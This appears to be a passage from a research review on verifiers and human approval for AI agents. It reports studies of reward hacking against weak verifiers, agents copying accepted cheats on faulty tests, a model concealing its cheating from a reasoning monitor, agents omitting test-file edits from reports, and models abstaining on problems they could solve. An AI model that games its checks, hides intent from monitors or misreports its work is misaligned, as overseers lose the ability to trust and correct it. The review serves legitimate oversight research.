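Training on preferred responses was the only method that helped all three models, and it never reduced adoption by more than 5 percentage points. Larger training runs might do better, but a developer who trains a model to defer cannot assume that a little extra training will teach it when not to defer.

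### From information to verdicts

These tools mostly return information, whereas a verifier gives a verdict. The override rate also describes models that consult a tool without having to defer to it. A model that strictly defers would have an override rate of 100% by definition.

A verdict may also be harder to question than a calculation, because an agent can redo a sum but can't check anything in the word "approved". However, an administrator's approval permits the deletion without requiring it, so an agent that finds evidence of a tax program can still decide not to delete.

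The source of the information can also matter a lot. When Yang and colleagues presented the same wrong calculations as information from the user instead of as tool results, the override rate for six models fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. For search results, it rose slightly, from 66.7% to 71.1%. The set-ups also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the source may not explain the whole change. The percentages for tools are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would follow a wrong verdict.

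These experiments also do not show that training a model to defer makes it more likely to accept wrong verdicts, because none of them compares models with and without such training. A developer could test this by giving both versions of a model wrong verdicts and counting how often each one follows them.

### When a verifier rejects correct work

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, came closer to testing wrong verdicts. They gave coding agents sequences of 20 requests from real software projects, each building on the code the agent had already written. Hidden tests checked the code after each request. In some runs, when the code failed, the agent received a message telling it to fix the code and submit again.

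For 100 projects, the researchers also sent this message at random after correct work. The table shows how many projects each model completed.

| Verifier | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
| Always right | 60 | 64 |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58 | 64 |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 47 | 53 |

After a false rejection, GPT-5.6 resubmitted the same code only 1.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra only 0.7%. These rates may overstate how much the models deferred to the verifier, because the message also told the agents to fix the code, so resubmitting it unchanged would have meant ignoring an instruction.

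About 97% of these unnecessary changes left GPT-5.6's work passing the tests, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra was similar. Their main effect was wasted work, which took up about a third of all model calls when the verifier rejected half of the correct submissions. The agent was more likely to break working code when it had to make the repair in a new conversation, without its memory of writing the code. In the completed runs of that kind, it did so after between 3.5% and 11.4% of false rejections.

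Cuadron and Gupta measured what happens when nobody reports a fault in an agent's work. They did not test a verifier that wrongly approves faulty work, but such an approval would leave the agent in much the same position. After an unreported fault, the next request failed about twice as often. This was partly because requests that followed a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the original developers' code.

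In this setting, a false acceptance is therefore usually worse than a false rejection. The same is true of the database, where a false rejection only leaves an old table in place.

### People who approve almost everything

When Anthropic made an automated check the default approver in Claude Code, it supported the change with its own study of how well people catch dangerous commands.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through the session, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

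| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers also did worse as sessions grew longer, while the classifier's performance did not change. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But Anthropic found signs of the same habit among real users, who approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. These users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests people pay more attention when a question concerns the direction of the work.

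The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests tire people out, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Its miss rate also depends on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the classifier missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

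People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

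Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert. People may also have welcomed some of the actions Yan counted as mistakes. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

Yan's results also show that fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions. Another group set rules in advance for when the agent should ask, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. When the agent asked this group about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action.

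Reports from real use support the idea that people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and attributed 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing an agent's work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

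### How asking more can catch less

If people become less careful with each request they review, an agent that defers more often makes its verifier worse. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of which are harmful. The administrator catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's study.

If the agent asks about all 200 actions and the harmful ones are evenly spread, one falls among the first 50 requests and three come later. The administrator catches on average

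1 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32

of them. If the agent asks about only 40 actions, including all four harmful ones, the administrator catches 4 × 0.17 = 0.68. Asking a fifth as often more than doubles the number caught.

This depends on the agent choosing well which actions to ask about, and many models choose poorly. But even if the 40 questions covered only two of the four harmful actions, the administrator would catch an average of 0.34 harmful actions, slightly more than if the agent had asked about everything.

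The rule for when to escalate to a fallible verifier treats the verifier's error rate e as fixed. If e rises with the number of questions, each question also makes later answers less reliable, so an agent should save its questions for decisions where a mistake would do serious damage.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 agent actions and a reviewer who is perfect for a fixed number of reviews and then grows steadily less reliable. When the reviewer began to tire after 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires instead of measuring it in people, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not establish the best escalation rate.

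### Models as verifiers

A model can be a poor judge of another model's work. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code without telling them who wrote it. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty programs. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A verifier that works well now may also fail when the developer upgrades the agent. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same small model checked school maths answers from models of different sizes. The verifier passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) offers an explanation: weak models often contradict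 themselves, while strong ones follow an early mistake through to a consistent but wrong conclusion.

A verifier misses some errors because it lacks the information needed to detect them. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model checked an answer three times without finding the error. It found the error when it could also read the passages the answer was supposed to be based on. Similarly, an administrator who sees only a table's name may approve deleting it, when a list of the programs that use the table would have led them to refuse.

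### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

A verifier can give less protection than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose an agent decides whether a company still needs each of 1,000 database tables and gets 100 of them wrong. A verifier answers the same question about each table, also gets 100 wrong, and approves the agent's decision whenever the two agree. The more their errors overlap, the fewer of the agent's mistakes the verifier catches.

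| | Unrelated mistakes | 60 mistakes in common |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agent's mistakes caught | 90 | 40 |
| Agent's mistakes passed | 10 | 60 |
| Correct decisions blocked | 90 | 40 |

If 60 of the verifier's errors fall on the same tables as the agent's, it passes six times as many mistakes as it would if its errors were unrelated to the agent's, even though its accuracy is still 90%. A verifier with only 80% accuracy but unrelated errors would pass just 20 mistakes, although it would also block 180 correct decisions.

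Adding more verifiers doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. A second verifier with 90% accuracy would reduce the 60 mistakes to about 6 if its own mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but would catch none of them if it went wrong on the same 60 tables. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem for repeated checks by one model and for checks by several models with similar weaknesses.

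Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree often by chance, so a fair measure has to remove that part. An earlier measure that they build on is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. In the example with 60 shared mistakes, the agent and verifier agree on 92% of tables. Chance alone would produce 82%, so k is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If their mistakes were unrelated, k would be 0. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

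Using this refined measure, they found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after they controlled for accuracy. They also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related bias on questions about medical images, where models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

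Other evidence suggests that verifiers from different companies can complement each other. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when they checked agents' work against a list of requirements. On average, 16.1% of the mistakes overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The mistakes may still be related, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model errs. The figures also measure overlap between verifiers, not between a verifier and the agent it checks.

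A human verifier may not be independent either. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). Apparently, the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and models both had most difficulty with errors of omission, where an argument lacks a necessary step. If an agent asked to delete the tax table without mentioning the program that runs every January, the administrator might not notice the omission.

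To measure how much a verifier adds, a developer should test it on mistakes the agent actually makes, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends. For the database, this means collecting deletions that the agent wrongly proposed and counting how many the administrator approves. The developer would need to repeat the test after further training, because training can change the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

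## What happens when the verifier can be gamed

A verifier that wrongly approves one harmful action in a hundred does little damage if these errors come up by chance, but far more if training rewards the agent for each one, because the agent then learns to produce them.

Suppose half the tables a coding agent proposes to delete are still needed. The administrator judges plainly described tables perfectly but approves deleting any table that the agent calls leftover test data. At first the agent uses that label in 1% of its proposals, regardless of what the table holds. The administrator approves half of the plain proposals and all of the labelled ones, so the agent earns twice the reward on average when it uses the label. If each round of training doubles the odds that the agent uses the label, it will use it in 91% of proposals after ten rounds. The share of needed tables that the administrator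 wrongly approves for deletion will rise from 1% to 91%, with no change in how the administrator judges proposals.

Gaming therefore raises h1, the harm rate while the verifier is working, which is the rate that deferring is supposed to lower.

### Errors a model can learn

If a verifier makes random errors during training, the model has nothing to exploit, because no way of answering reliably earns undeserved reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and corrupted the verifier in different ways.

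| Verifier's error | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Improves more slowly, ends about as high |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Improves more slowly, ends about as high |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

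When the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to nearly 100% by about the 50th training step. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because the model could add "Certainly" to otherwise sound reasoning, but to use "python" it wrote a program and made up the output.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the result. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, and one pattern of errors did more damage than another with a higher error rate.

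### When reward rises and correctness falls

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check provides the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when such training makes a model worse. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q).

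Training raises p, because p is the average reward. Correctness nevertheless falls whenever

p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises).

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Moya and colleagues prove that, in their idealised version of training, reward rises while correctness falls over some period if and only if this condition holds at some moment.

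The table illustrates the mechanism with a model that has only three possible responses: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and a wrong one that it rejects. The model's invented starting rates for these responses are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the table shows how they change over ten equal training updates.

| Updates | Accepted (p) | Wrong share of accepted (q) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
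| 0 | 40.0% | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 81.7% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 9.5% |

The reward more than doubles. Correctness improves at first, because training moves the model away from the rejected response, and then drops below its starting level. A developer who checked correctness only after three updates would have seen only the improvement.

In this small model, the wrong response gains on the correct one only if it is already more common. Real networks may behave differently, because an update that favours one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Moya and colleagues identify two forces that can make accepted errors more common. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so a larger share helps them grow. Second, learning what separates correct responses from rejected ones can also push the model towards accepted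 errors. For example, a coding agent rewarded for citing evidence that a table is unused might drift towards inventing that evidence.

In a simulation with a somewhat richer model, correctness kept improving when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong. Starting with few accepted errors helped in this simulation, but Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that developers cannot rely on it.

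### What an audit adds

Studying the training record more closely may not reveal the problem. Two companies could have administrators who approve every table described as test data, with the description always true at one company and often false at the other. If the agents make the same proposals and receive the same verdicts, their records are identical, and no program that reads only the record can tell which company is losing data. Moya and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that no adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct responses. Knowledge of the task from outside the record can remove this limit.

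An audit supplies such knowledge by checking whether some of the accepted responses were correct. Moya and colleagues push the model away from the errors the audit finds, but only in directions that leave the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged. Whatever probability the accepted errors lose therefore goes to correct responses.

An experiment tested the method on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with an audit of every accepted answer and 95.2% with an audit of about a quarter of them.

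A partial audit was bound to do well here, because cheating by copying the hint was so common that any sample would include many examples. The audits in this experiment were also never wrong. A partial audit could miss a rarer trick, and Moya and colleagues add that their estimate of the correction does not cover responses that have no chance of selection. This is a reason to audit a random sample of the database's approved deletions, including kinds that nobody suspects.

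### Weak and strong verifiers

A more accurate verifier leaves the model less to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, while a verifier model scored each answer against a list of criteria for that question. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect the training.

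Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong verifier, reward and scores moved together. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
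|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column covers all criteria and the second only new credits, so they are not directly comparable. By the end of the medical training, about two-thirds of the apparent progress under the weak verifier was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

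Even the strong verifier could not make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who did not use them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. An administrator who scored proposals only on whether they gave a table's size, owner and date of last use would have the same problem, because an agent could supply all three without finding out whether anyone needed the table.

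Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require a panel. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them. This likelihood rose and levelled off as the panel's scores did, and the two correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 within each training run. The proof by Moya and colleagues rules out a guarantee for every possible task, so a measure can still work on these tasks.

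### Which mistakes do the damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of verifier error on one task. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an agent's request. The researchers could calculate exactly which features of the request had decided the outcome, so they could train the model on a flawed score while tracking the true one, which started at 0.731 out of 1.

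| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Doesn't penalise irrelevant reasons | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Where a table row has two figures, they come from separate training runs. The verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm, because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this training method depends on that ranking. The verifier that checked only the decision soon passed everything, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations when there are ten features.

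The model gamed only the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons. It learned to cite eight features when three had decided the outcome, because a long enough list was bound to include the right ones. That verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and accounted for how many training steps had any effect. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too strictly. When they repeated the work with different software and a second model, generous verifiers again did more damage, but the size of the effect varied widely. They recommend erring towards strictness. Egashira and colleagues' results support this advice, since false rejections in their experiments mostly delayed learning, while false acceptances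 could stop or reverse it.

### Rewards for asking and abstaining

Training a model to defer usually means rewarding it for consulting the verifier, and a model can earn that reward without becoming safer. *LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had to guard against this when training a model to decide whether two photographs show the same object. The model can answer directly or call a verifier that compares small regions in detail. It earns points for a right answer, for calling the verifier when needed, and for using the correct format.

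If the developers just added these points together, the model could collect credit for checking even when its answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore limit the extra points for a wrong answer to a gain of at most 0.06 or a loss of at most 0.12. The model was right 80.7% of the time with these limits, 77.1% with looser limits of 0.10 and 0.20, and 79.5% when the extra points didn't apply to wrong answers at all. The comparison reports only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model with looser limits was checking needlessly.

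The model also had to learn when checking was worthwhile. Guo and colleagues labelled each training question by whether the verifier's evidence had turned a wrong answer into a right one. When trained without these labels, the model called the verifier on 30.7% of questions instead of 12.1%, and was right slightly less often.

These safeguards work because the developers know the right answers. When no one discovers a wrong deletion until months later, the agent has already earned full credit for asking.

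Models can exploit rewards for abstaining too. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a right answer and lost 1 for saying "I don't know".

The penalty matters most when the model is unsure whether a question is answerable. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of being answerable, and the model would solve it 40% of the time if it is. Answering then earns an average reward of 0.2. Saying "I don't know" with a good explanation earns an average of 0.5 without the penalty and 0 with it, so the penalty makes answering the better choice.

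Without the penalty, the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions and answered 46.1% of them correctly. With the penalty, it declined 20.4% and answered 57.2% correctly. But it recognised only 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, down from 82.4%, so the penalty also discouraged some justified abstentions.

A second model decides whether an explanation is right and should get the 0.7, and that model can also be gamed. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training to make this harder. OpenAI's graders for broken tasks have the same weakness.

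Other training schemes add penalties for needless questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 0.8 for a question that targets nothing on a list of missing items, and 2 if the model is still asking on the last turn. Li and colleagues reward questions only when a query is ambiguous, and deduct 0.3 for asking about a clear one. Their 7-billion-parameter model still asked about 26% of clear queries, compared with 87% of ambiguous ones.

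### When the safe answer always pays

Asking and abstaining are easy to exploit when they earn a guaranteed reward, while an honest attempt earns one only if it succeeds. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this comparison. If an unchecked answer always earns a reward of b, and a checked attempt earns r with probability p, the paper's simplest rule predicts that training will favour the attempt when pr is greater than b and the unchecked answer when pr is less than b.

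They tested the rule on school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model initially solved 70% of the problems it attempted. At that accuracy, an attempt scores less on average than "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model learned to say "I don't know" to at least 80% of problems. A developer who counted only its mistakes would think it very cautious, although it had given up on many problems it could solve. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, probably because its accuracy improved quickly enough during training to make attempts worthwhile.

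Rewarding the careful answer too heavily can also do harm. In another task, models judged whether programs were faulty, and earned a reward for calling a program faulty if they gave an input on which it failed. When the average reward from trying to find such an input was three times the reward for calling the program correct, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs after training, down from 80% and 74% before. A coding agent rewarded too heavily for finding tables that someone still needs might likewise warn about every table.

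A model that learns to give the answer that earns more reward may still contain information about which answer is true. Before a model received this kind of training, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on its internal activity in a logic task. The classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of problem well after the model had learned to give the unchecked answer almost every time. In those runs, training changed the model's answers much more than the internal information behind them.

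### Cheats that spread between agents

An accepted error can also affect agents that nobody is training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could report the test or submit a correct program that failed it. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier programs, labelled accepted or rejected.

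After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, while 4% did when the record contained only honest work. Some agents also cheated without an example. When the instructions said that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such statement.

Correcting the verdict afterwards helped only partly. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an acceptance as permission, and that they can learn a method that gets past the test even from a rejected cheat. If so, removing rejected cheats from the shared record might work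 better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. In one experiment, of 80 agents, 61 cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

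These agents' weights never changed, so the experiments concern behaviour at run time. They show that a false accept can do more harm than a developer would see by evaluating agents one at a time. If an administrator wrongly approves one deletion, other agents that can read the approval may take it as permission to delete similar tables. The effect mostly stayed within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

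### Choosing what the verifier sees

A model that has never trained against a verifier can still influence the verifier's verdict through what it reports and leaves out. For example, an agent might ask to delete a tax table without mentioning that a program still uses it.

The agents in Gomez's experiment rarely mentioned that they had changed test files, so a reviewer who relied on their reports would have missed nearly all the edits. Verifiers also found a stronger model's mistakes harder to spot, although that model was not trying to hide them. Neither result shows that an agent selected its evidence to win approval, but an omission does the same damage whether or not it is deliberate.

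Training can also teach a model to game its verifier. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect a model's cheating by reading its reasoning. When the developers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised heavily for it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intention.

Audits during training can reduce gaming that a model has learned from its rewards, but selective reporting needs a different remedy. The verifier needs evidence that the agent did not choose, such as the database's own log of which programs read each table. Anthropic's check for Claude Code partly meets this need by ignoring the agent's explanations, but the agent still chooses which commands to propose.

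A developer can also measure the problems separately. To detect learned gaming, the developer could have the same verifier judge proposals from the model before and after training, then count the false accepts in each set. To detect selective reporting, the developer could have two administrators judge the same proposals, one with only the agent's report and the other with the full logs. If the administrator with only the report approved many more harmful deletions, the agent's reports would be leaving out facts that mattered.
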